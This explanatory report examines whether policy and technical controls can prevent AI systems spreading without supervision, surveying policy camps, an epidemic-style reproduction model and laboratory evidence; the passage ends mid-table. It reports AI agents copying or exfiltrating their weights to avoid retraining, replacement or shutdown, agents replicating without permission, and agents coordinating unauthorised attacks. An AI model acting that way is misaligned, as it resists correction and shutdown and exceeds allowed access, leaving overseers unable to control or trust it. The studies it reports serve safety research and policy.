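# Can controls prevent the unsupervised spread of AI systems?

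## What unsupervised AI proliferation means and where controls could act

Unsupervised AI proliferation is the spread of AI systems that run without a person or organisation that can oversee and stop them and actually does so. Each such running system is an unsupervised copy. A thief might start one on hired servers and then lose track of it. An AI agent, meaning a model joined to software that lets it act on a computer, might set one up on somebody else's machine without human help. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) offer a mathematical theory of how a population of such agents could take off, and they say that nobody has yet observed this happening. People in the debate about controls disagree on whether controls could prevent the spread or could at best postpone it or keep it small.

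Both "can" and "does" matter in the definition. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home supervises it in this sense, even if carelessly, because she sees it running and can shut it down. An agent inside a company's own data centre may be unsupervised if nobody is watching it. Crawley and Tanaka point to an incident of July 2026 in which agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure and used it to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems. OpenAI owned the machines and could switch them off, but that ability is useful only once somebody notices the problem.

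### What a working copy needs

To run on a new machine, an AI agent needs its weights, inference software and a harness. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Inference software loads the weights and computes the model's output. The harness is the software that lets the model act as an agent, with tools, memory and instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists much the same parts in its definition of self-replication, which is when an agent puts a complete, working replica of its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision.

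The weights account for nearly all of an AI agent's size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a mid-sized model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes and which needs two data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at around a terabyte, which still fits on a shop-bought drive. The harness is much smaller. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, a popular free harness, gives a model a lasting identity and memory through a handful of text files. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, the files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest.

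That difference in size allows a lighter kind of copy, in which an agent transfers only its instructions and memory to a new server and rents its model from a provider over the internet. The agent needs no GPU of its own, and the files transfer in about a second. But it depends on other companies. The company that hosts the server can shut it down, the model provider can refuse to serve it, and a payment service can freeze its money.

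*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that a provider has less control over a renting copy than it seems, because the same text files work with any model that is capable enough. An agent that loses one provider can switch to another, or to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), which no provider can shut off. If the agent can also get the hardware to run that model, it becomes a full copy. The post expects renting copies to cause trouble sooner than full copies but to do less harm, closer to that of computer viruses.

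An AI system that "copies itself" may spread a different model. The closed models that Air and colleagues tested run only on their developers' servers and could not copy their own weights, so the experiment had them install an open-weight model instead. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from a public website without being prompted. Crawley and Tanaka avoid the question of whether the copy is the same model by counting active systems that can help add more. Their count excludes stored weight files and hacked machines on which nothing is running. This is sensible for measuring growth, but it can overstate how much has been removed, because a stored file can be run again later.

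### Three routes to an unsupervised copy

A seeding event is one that puts the first unsupervised copy of an AI system into the world. It can happen in three ways: open release, theft or leak, and self-replication.

In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. This is ordinary practice, and the November 2025 key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Most people who download a model presumably keep an eye on what they run, so a release need not itself be a seeding event. But the developer, the only party that could have watched every copy, can no longer do so. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor and limit use, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it can do none of this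 for downloaded copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that the developer also cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as international and irreversible. That is surely right about the weights, since nobody can recall them, but it does not determine how many copies will run unattended.

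Theft or leak covers weights that leave a developer against its will, through an intruder, an employee or carelessness. The developer has more than one file to guard. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, notes that ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips and saves versions along the way. Unlike a developer who publishes weights, a thief may have good reason to keep them private. If only a small group has them, Barnett thinks the authorities might still be able to stop them spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that they had succeeded.

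An AI agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The testing organisation METR calls roughly this idea "autonomous replication and adaptation", OpenAI calls it "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind calls it "self-proliferation" (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). These threat models also include other abilities, such as acquiring resources and self-improvement, so a system might copy itself and still fall well short of what they describe.

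Crawley and Tanaka describe several ways a population of AI agents could grow. The agents could use stolen access keys to run more agents, install open-weight models on machines they have broken into, move their own weights out of the developer's control, or recruit AI systems that are already running. Only moving their own weights requires them to defeat the developer's security around those weights. These routes reinforce one another, because every open release adds to the models that a self-replicating agent could install.

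Air and colleagues distinguish self-spreading agents that people launch deliberately from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Either kind can spread by any of the three routes. If a criminal group runs a network of copies and can still steer them and turn them off, it is, strictly speaking, supervising them, though the law can't easily reach it. The copies become fully unsupervised when the group loses control of them, loses interest or goes to prison.

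If a copy of an AI system has no operator, there is no one to prosecute or sanction. There is also no one to pay its bills or repair it when it breaks, which makes it harder for the copy to keep running. A company that finds an unfamiliar agent on its servers may be unable to tell whether it has an operator, so security on the machines has to work in either case.

### Five points where a control could act

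The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, built a set of tests around the abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild. UK AISI's *RepliBench* names four: obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting there without coming back under human control. On that analysis an agent that lacks any one of them probably cannot replicate on its own, so each is a place to intervene. The tests measure ability, though, and a control can also work on what a model is inclined to do. Taking that in, and taking in release and theft as well, there are five points at which a control could act:

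- The developer's premises, where security keeps the weights in and where the developer decides whether to publish them.
- The model itself. Training can make a model refuse to copy itself or to help with copying, and a tamper-resistant safeguard is a restriction that its designers intend to survive further training by whoever holds the weights.
- Computing hardware, through rules on who may buy or rent the chips and through monitoring of what the chips run.
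- The machines and networks a copy would enter. This is mostly ordinary computer security, plus the identity checks of hosting companies and payment services.
- Removal after spread: finding running copies and shutting them down.

An open release gives up the first of these by choice, and a theft defeats it. Both also give other people control over the model's training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that malicious users can remove safety features, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged the technical protections for open-weight models immature. If they still are, control has to rely mostly on hardware, network security and removal once weights are out.

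Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so hardware controls that would catch a developer could easily miss a copy. A copy that rents its model escapes controls on chip ownership, but it has to go through the model provider. The type of copy also affects how easily it can be removed. A full copy produces signs that defenders can look for, such as very large file transfers and heavy GPU use, while a renting copy resembles any other small web service that calls a model.

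### What "effective" can mean

People who say that controls would work, or would not, often have different aims in mind. At least four hide in the word "effective".

Preventing every unsupervised copy is the strictest aim, because a single failure defeats it, probably permanently for that model. Barnett applies a similar standard to models capable of catastrophe. He concludes that governments do best never to let such a model be created, since no one can prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model is gone. Delaying the first unsupervised copy is a different aim, measured by how long the delay lasts. Security that holds for two years and then breaks has failed at prevention, but it may still have been very valuable if defenders used that time.

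A third aim is to keep the number of copies from growing once some exist. The last is to limit the harm they do, however many there are. The outcomes UK AISI describes range from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. One copy at the bad end could do more damage than a thousand at the mild end, so the number of copies alone is not enough to judge the danger.

Cadotte (2026) also argues in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a mathematical study of AI populations that reproduce, that the objective determines which quantity a control must limit, such as the peak number of copies, their total over time, the chance of crossing some threshold or the number of harmful acts. A control can limit one of these while another increases.

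### The reproduction number

Whether numbers grow comes down to a quantity familiar from epidemics. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it:

R = attempts per day × success rate × days before removal

In an invented example, a copy makes 2 attempts a day to set up another, 10% of attempts succeed, and the copy runs for an average of 10 days before removal. Each copy therefore produces an average of R = 2 × 0.10 × 10 = 2 new copies. If the rates stay constant, each copy adds 0.2 copies a day while removal eliminates a tenth of the population, so the population grows by about 10% a day and doubles roughly every 7 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9). After a month, one copy has become about 20 on average. In general, the population shrinks towards zero if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1, although a population that starts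 from a single copy can still die out by chance.

None of these inputs is a measurement of real spread. Air and colleagues recorded success rates from 0 to 81%, depending on the model, against targets built to be easy. The ten days match the median time they cite for companies to detect an intrusion, but detection comes before removal and does not guarantee it.

Controls can lower each term in the formula. A model that refuses to copy itself makes fewer attempts, better network security and scarcer hardware lower the success rate, and faster removal shortens the time each copy survives. In the example, cutting removal time from 10 days to 4 lowers R to 0.8, as does cutting the success rate from 10% to 4%. R indicates whether the population grows or shrinks, but not how fast. The population halves about every 14 days with faster removal and about every 35 days with the lower success rate.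 R also leaves out controls at the developer's premises, which affect how often a first copy gets loose but, for closed weights, have little effect on what it does afterwards.

Crawley and Tanaka use a closely related test. In their basic model, a population grows when the success rate, multiplied by the number of copies each success adds, exceeds the share of copies lost during one attempt. With one copy per success, this is the same condition as R above 1. They then let the success rate vary. If agents pool their discoveries, a larger group may succeed more often, so R rises with population size. In one illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need 20% to maintain their numbers, so R is 0.5 and the group shrinks. Under the same conditions, a group of more than about 463 would grow. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory, but it means that an R measured on a handful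 of agents may not hold for thousands.

Cadotte shows that even when R is reliably below 1 and every lineage dies out, the population as a whole can persist if new copies keep escaping. It can even grow without limit if escapes become more frequent without limit. In the earlier example, where copies are removed after 4 days and R is 0.8, a single escape leads to 5 copies on average, counting the first, before the lineage ends. With one new escape every day, about 20 copies are running at any given time for as long as the escapes continue.

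## Four answers to whether controls can work

The debate about controls has produced four main answers. Advocates of nonproliferation think governments and companies can keep dangerous AI in few hands if they guard model weights and chips. Advocates of adaptation think these controls only delay the spread of dangerous AI, and they care most about what society does in the meantime. Advocates of resilience expect the controls to fail and think that relying on them would leave everyone less safe. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because controlling one afterwards would be much harder.

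Most of these arguments were originally about misuse by terrorists or criminals who obtain a capable model. An unsupervised copy may have no one directing it, and not all of the arguments hold in that case.

### Nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for nonproliferation in a 2025 paper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an unusually clear version of the view and summarizes the reasoning. AI systems keep getting better at coding and science, and at some point they will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Enough people would try, current defences would not reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. So the only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to the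 models. Toner rejects that conclusion but thinks the reasoning before it is basically right.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three barriers against malicious actors. Governments would track advanced chips to limit who gets them. Developers would secure the weights of any model that bad actors could badly misuse, and build in safeguards that make the model less helpful to an attacker. Each barrier partly compensates if another fails. Someone who steals the weights still needs chips to run them, someone who buys chips still needs weights, and someone who only rents access is still limited by the safeguards. The paper addresses rivalry between great powers separately, through a scheme of mutual deterrence.

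This approach is attractive for preventing unsupervised copies because it does not depend on who or what is trying to start one. A barrier that keeps weights or chips from a criminal also keeps them from an AI agent acting on its own, even if nobody ever learns who was behind the attempt.

Some AI developers hold a narrower version of this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that open-weight models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, since developers can hardly guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he opposes banning American businesses from using them, because he thinks the people to worry about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He would rather stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate, though a ban on using its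 open-weight competitors would presumably have helped him more than the position he took.

The weights barrier fails if any developer with a comparable model publishes its weights or has them stolen, since a copy needs only one set of weights. Even if every developer keeps its weights safe, other people can train an equivalent model for less each year. The argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors works only if the barriers hold for as long as the capability stays dangerous, which might be indefinitely. The chip barrier also has to work on a small scale. The model that Air and colleagues used in their copying experiment needs two GPUs, and a government that can spot a new data centre may not know who owns two GPUs.

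### Adaptation

Toner's objection starts from a distinction between two policy targets. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The cost of training the most capable models keeps rising, so only a few organisations can afford it and governments can hope to keep track of them. But the cost of reaching a particular level of ability drops quickly once somebody has reached it. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

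As an analogy, she asks what would have happened if a small nuclear bomb had required less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, inspectors could have watched the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would have become more invasive every year while catching less.

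Self-copying seems to require a fixed level of capability. An agent only has to be good enough to get past the defences on the machines it reaches, even if other agents are more capable. If the leading models can do this now, cheaper ones will probably be able to later, and a government relying on access restrictions would have to restrict more and more models.

Toner criticises open-source advocates who end the argument there, because if dangerous abilities are going to spread, society needs some other protection. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning for recovery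 after a major attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not a cybersecurity expert.

Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example by keeping new frontier models private for a while. Toner supports that kind of limited nonproliferation. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

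For self-copying agents, the reproduction number (R) can show whether defenders used a buffer well. If they use the time to speed up removal or lower the success rate of copying enough to bring R below 1, each outbreak will tend to die out. A two-year delay in which they did neither would only postpone the same growth.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that limiting how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread of a given capability, so it can succeed even when the number of copies does not fall. They present adaptation as a complement to limits on spread.

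*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the think tank RAND, gives a version of this answer that appeals to national self-interest. It draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that complex and tightly connected systems will have some accidents whatever safety devices people add. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents, partly because companies are putting them into systems that were already complex. He cites a survey in which only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

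Jackson argues that if accidents will happen anyway, countries should compare their gains from AI after subtracting the damage. A country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still gain more overall if it handles incidents better. He thinks resilience matters more as incidents spread more easily between systems, and he compares AI risk to fire, which can start from one untended campfire. Self-copying agents would be an extreme case of such spread. His argument rests on hypothetical scenarios rather than measured losses, but it gives governments a reason to prepare even if they doubt warnings of AI catastrophe.

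Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she is not optimistic that society would adapt. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, leaving hardly any time to prepare. She also says her argument does not cover loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to bad actors with better tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she feels "much less sanguine" about that.

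So her argument applies much better to a network of copies that a criminal launches and then abandons than to a highly capable agent that escapes on its own. Ordinary adaptation may still be enough against an escaped agent of modest ability, since most of the defences that stop it also stop human intruders.

Toner also thinks part of the disagreement is a misunderstanding. When she presses people who advocate nonproliferation, many turn out to worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse. They want only a short delay, such as holding back open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, which is close to her own view. She does not think this applies to Hendrycks and his co-authors, who say explicitly that they want to keep misusable models from bad actors indefinitely.

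### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like earlier ones and urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They use the term for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights.

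Their argument that such policies are infeasible overlaps with Toner's. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A state or a rich company can afford to train a leading model, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, monitoring the data centres where it happens becomes less practical, so restrictions would have to become harsher to have the same effect.

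Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the others in claiming that nonproliferation does damage even while it seems to work. With fewer developers, more applications depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model exposes every application that uses it. They compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread through a huge number of them. A society that relies on secrecy is also poorly prepared when the weights leak, because it has neglected its other defences. If only a few companies can build the leading models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs.

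Narayanan and Kapoor are also doubtful about safeguards inside a model, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish a harmful task from a harmless one. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. Self-copying poses a somewhat similar problem, because renting a server, moving a large file and starting a program are all routine jobs for an AI agent that helps a system administrator. Narayanan and Kapoor still want developers to keep safeguards, which can slow casual attackers, but they want the main defences to be in the places that attackers target.

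That means email filters, browser protection, well-maintained software and checks on dangerous purchases. They think AI helps with much of this, because defenders can use it to find flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers exploit them. They cite Google, which added language models to its automated tools for testing open-source software and found potential security problems more effectively. If developers make models useless for finding such flaws, defenders lose a tool, but determined attackers can still train their own models.

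In their newer essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If nonproliferation can delay wide availability only that long, they say, the urgent task is to prepare for it. A longer delay would require restricting open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They challenge supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, require approval for every new model or restrict researchers' movement between countries.

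They count an intervention as more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The responsibility criterion is hard to apply to unsupervised copies. If a criminal misuses a model, a government can in principle punish the criminal and leave the developer alone. But if a copy has no operator, any burden falls on someone who did not choose the harm, whether the developer, the hosting company or the owner of the machine it runs on.

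Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the computer worm, which also copies itself without human direction. They say society dealt with worms through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, rewards for reporting flaws and faster patching, without restricting access to computers. But they admit that attackers briefly had a complete advantage, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defending against AI may also be harder than the precedent suggests, because a conventional worm stops spreading when people patch the flaw it uses, whereas a capable AI agent could look for another one.

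Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, fund defences, set up early warning and help schools, hospitals and small utilities that cannot protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not known for doing this well and has done little so far. They think this is one reason restrictions on AI companies look so tempting, since the executive can impose those by itself. They may be right, but this also means their preferred defence mostly does not exist yet.

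Narayanan and Kapoor make the most important concession in the 2025 essay, where they accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence and that promoting open models could make one harder to control. They recommend promoting openness cautiously for now and being ready to change course. If AI became more dangerous, governments could stop further releases, but they could not take back open models that developers had already released.

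The difference between resilience and adaptation is now quite small. Both camps want investment in defences, and in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and give defenders time to prepare. They and Toner now disagree mainly about how much a few months of delay is worth.

### Halting development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, at MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They fear that developers will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that this could lead to human extinction. Their argument about when to stop applies directly to unsupervised copying, though that is not their main concern.

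As long as no dangerous model exists, governments need to control only training, which takes a lot of hardware. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control inference as well, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures. They want governments to set a low limit on training early, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability.

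Their draft agreement has the United States and China lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. It limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the training.
- Above 10²⁴, the agreement prohibits training.

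The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models already available in 2025, took roughly four and five times as many operations to train, respectively, as the limit allows.

To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a common data-centre GPU, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and developers need thousands of them for frontier work.

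Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could reach it without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

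The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring, but allows work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about them. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

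Scher and colleagues also reply to people who would rather adapt. They argue that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may stay cheap to carry out and be infeasibly hard to defend against. Even if defenders win in the long run, attackers may do great damage first. Scher and colleagues also address the objection that their agreement would help authoritarian governments. They concede that some of its powers could be abused, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world.

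Even if the agreement worked perfectly, it would not prevent unsupervised copies of the models that people already have. It deliberately leaves existing AI in use and lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, enough to run eight copies of a model that needs two. It could prevent copies of much more capable models. That would help a great deal if the main danger comes from future models, but rather little if today's open-weight models are already good enough to spread and do serious harm.

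*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post, argues that the risk of AI agents copying themselves justifies a treaty. If an agent can earn enough to pay for its own computing, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown, the post says, it will be too late to stop it, because eradicating it would cost too much and any surviving copy could spread again. The author puts the chance that this would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%, a personal judgment that applies to agents that can adapt fully. The author also accepts that early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that society might stop them. The case for a treaty therefore depends on how quickly agents get from copying themselves to adapting, and the author doesn't know whether that would take six months or five years.

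The biggest obstacle to a halt is a lack of political will, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Governments might also run secret projects. The limits also depend on capability gains requiring very large training runs, which Scher and colleagues say may already be changing as developers get more out of computation during inference. In 2025 they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay would weaken it.

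MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) collects official Chinese statements that might point towards an agreement. One calls on the international community to set up risk warning and response mechanisms and to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". This is encouraging for anyone who wants talks, but it falls far short of agreeing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

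### The red line on self-copying

Scientists from China and the West tried to write a rule against AI self-copying when they met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule covers making exact copies and creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities.

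Because of that wider wording, an agent that installs a different model of equal strength still breaks the rule, but installing a weaker model seems to be allowed, even if that model can spread. So whether the closed models that Air and colleagues tested crossed the red line by installing an open-weight model depends on how the two compare in strength.

The rule also concerns what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it, so someone has to decide what counts as being able. A model that copies itself onto easy targets in a test might do much worse on a well-defended network, or much better with an improved harness. A developer could test a model honestly, find that it lacks the ability the rule covers, and publish its weights. A year later, someone else could give it that ability with better software.

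A prohibition can be enforced only if it binds someone and somebody else can detect and end a breach. The scientists in Beijing could not bind anyone. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that their statement also set out measures to keep developers from crossing the red lines, and that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm about the statement the next day. But a government would still have to make the measures law.

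Ending a breach is harder still. An earlier statement from the same series of meetings, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends red lines that would require immediately terminating an AI system, "including all copies". A company can do this if every copy runs on its own servers, but if some run on other people's machines, somebody would have to find them all, and people disagree about whether that is possible.

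The red line is more useful before release. A regulator could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that crosses it, and could check by testing the model while the developer still has the only copy. The rule would then apply to developers, whom the regulator can locate, rather than to AI systems.

### Where the answers disagree

None of the four camps has stated a view on every disputed point, so some of these entries are inferred from a camp's premises.

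| Disputed point | Nonproliferation (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Adaptation (Toner; Bernardi and colleagues; Jackson) | Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Halting development (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying ability | One more reason to restrict access to capable models | Cheaper models will gain it after the leading ones do, so forecast it and prepare | Strengthen the machines and networks that copies would enter | Stop training before models can cause a catastrophe by running |
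| Weights | Developers can and should lock them down | Secrecy delays the spread, and a short delay is worth having | Leaks will happen, and others will match the capability within months | Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as training |
| Hardware | Track advanced chips to keep them from malicious actors | Controls can limit very large training clusters but not a few GPUs | Monitoring gets less practical as training gets cheaper | Monitor every large group of chips, leaving up to 16 H100s free |
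| Removal of copies | Too unreliable to depend on, so prevent access | Improve response and recovery before the capability spreads | Limit the damage even if some copies survive | Too uncertain to depend on for a catastrophic model |
| Cost to research | Outsiders lose access to the weights of the most capable models | Small if the delay is short | High, because only a few companies' staff could study leading models in depth | High within AI, because the agreement bans some research outright |

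## Whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help

In laboratory tests, AI agents can already copy themselves to another machine without human help. Researchers disagree about what this means outside the laboratory, because nearly all the evidence comes from machines that the experimenters gave the agent access to or left poorly defended.

The experiments measure either an agent's ability to copy itself when told to or its inclination to try without being told. An agent needs both to escape on its own, but it needs only the ability if a criminal deliberately launches it to copy itself.

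### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the easier part of the task, giving each agent access to the target machine from the start. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they connected 32 language models to the same general-purpose harness and told each agent to replicate itself, without explaining how. They chose open-weight models because a copy that relies on a closed model stops working when the developer turns off its server. Each agent had ten trials. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model and harness was running at the end and responded to queries.

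Eleven of the 32 agents tested could copy themselves without human help. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The smaller model's rate is imprecise because it reflects one success in ten trials. Every agent that succeeded used a model that scored above about 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability.

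OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own models, which ranked higher on many public leaderboards than the models the Fudan group tested. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies published few details of their harnesses, so nobody could check whether the models would have done better with a different one. The companies also set different tasks, testing separate skills such as installing an open-weight model. The Fudan group's test of copying was more complete but in some ways easier, because its agents started with a working installation of themselves that they could inspect and reproduce.

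The target was a software container on a laboratory server, and no one was trying to keep the agent out. Pan and colleagues also tried targets with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some of those runs also succeeded. They showed that software running on a personal computer could copy a model. They did not test whether an agent could get onto someone else's machine.

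In UK AISI's RepliBench (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested the components of self-replication separately, giving five leading models 86 tasks that covered the four abilities an agent would need to replicate in the wild. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

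That score counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a task with a 50% chance of at least one success in ten has about a 7% chance of success on any single try. With ten tries at each stage, an agent would get through four such stages in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With one try at each, it would almost never finish. Real agents can often retry a failed step, though some failures will alert the defender. RepliBench never ran the stages together, so its results don't show how often an agent would get through all of them.

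### Copying that nobody requested

In September 2025 Zhang and colleagues published *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, which tested whether AI agents would try to copy themselves. They gave agents control of a cluster, a group of machines managed by one program, and put them under pressure from heavy workloads or the threat of termination. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate themselves.

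Self-copying is less worrying when an agent does it to handle a heavy workload, since a human administrator might also start more copies of an overloaded service, and many companies do this automatically. The copies in the experiment also stayed within a cluster that the experimenters controlled. But an agent that starts copies without permission can leave its operator unaware of how many are running, so some may run with almost no supervision.

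Copying to avoid replacement or retraining is more worrying. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. After the experimenters trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another 2024 study, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that a new model would replace them. Pan and colleagues saw agents copy themselves after discovering, during an unrelated task, that someone meant to shut them down.

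Experimenters built all of these artificial situations to bring the behaviour out. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. These findings are compatible, because a model that never copies itself unprompted in ordinary use may still do so when its input shows that someone is about to replace it.

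Air and colleagues expect agents to become more inclined to copy themselves as developers train them to pursue longer-term goals, since an agent that is shut down halfway can't finish its job. This prediction comes from theory, and experiments so far can't show how strong the effect would be. Models may also become more able to copy themselves while developers get better at training them not to. That training would help prevent unsupervised copying only in models whose training the developer still controls.

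### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research combined breaking into a server and copying a model in a single test. They told an agent to get into a named server and install a complete working model there, together with its harness, then gave it no further help. A run counted as a success once the new model answered queries, whether or not it spread further.

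The results below are for the first target. The number after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
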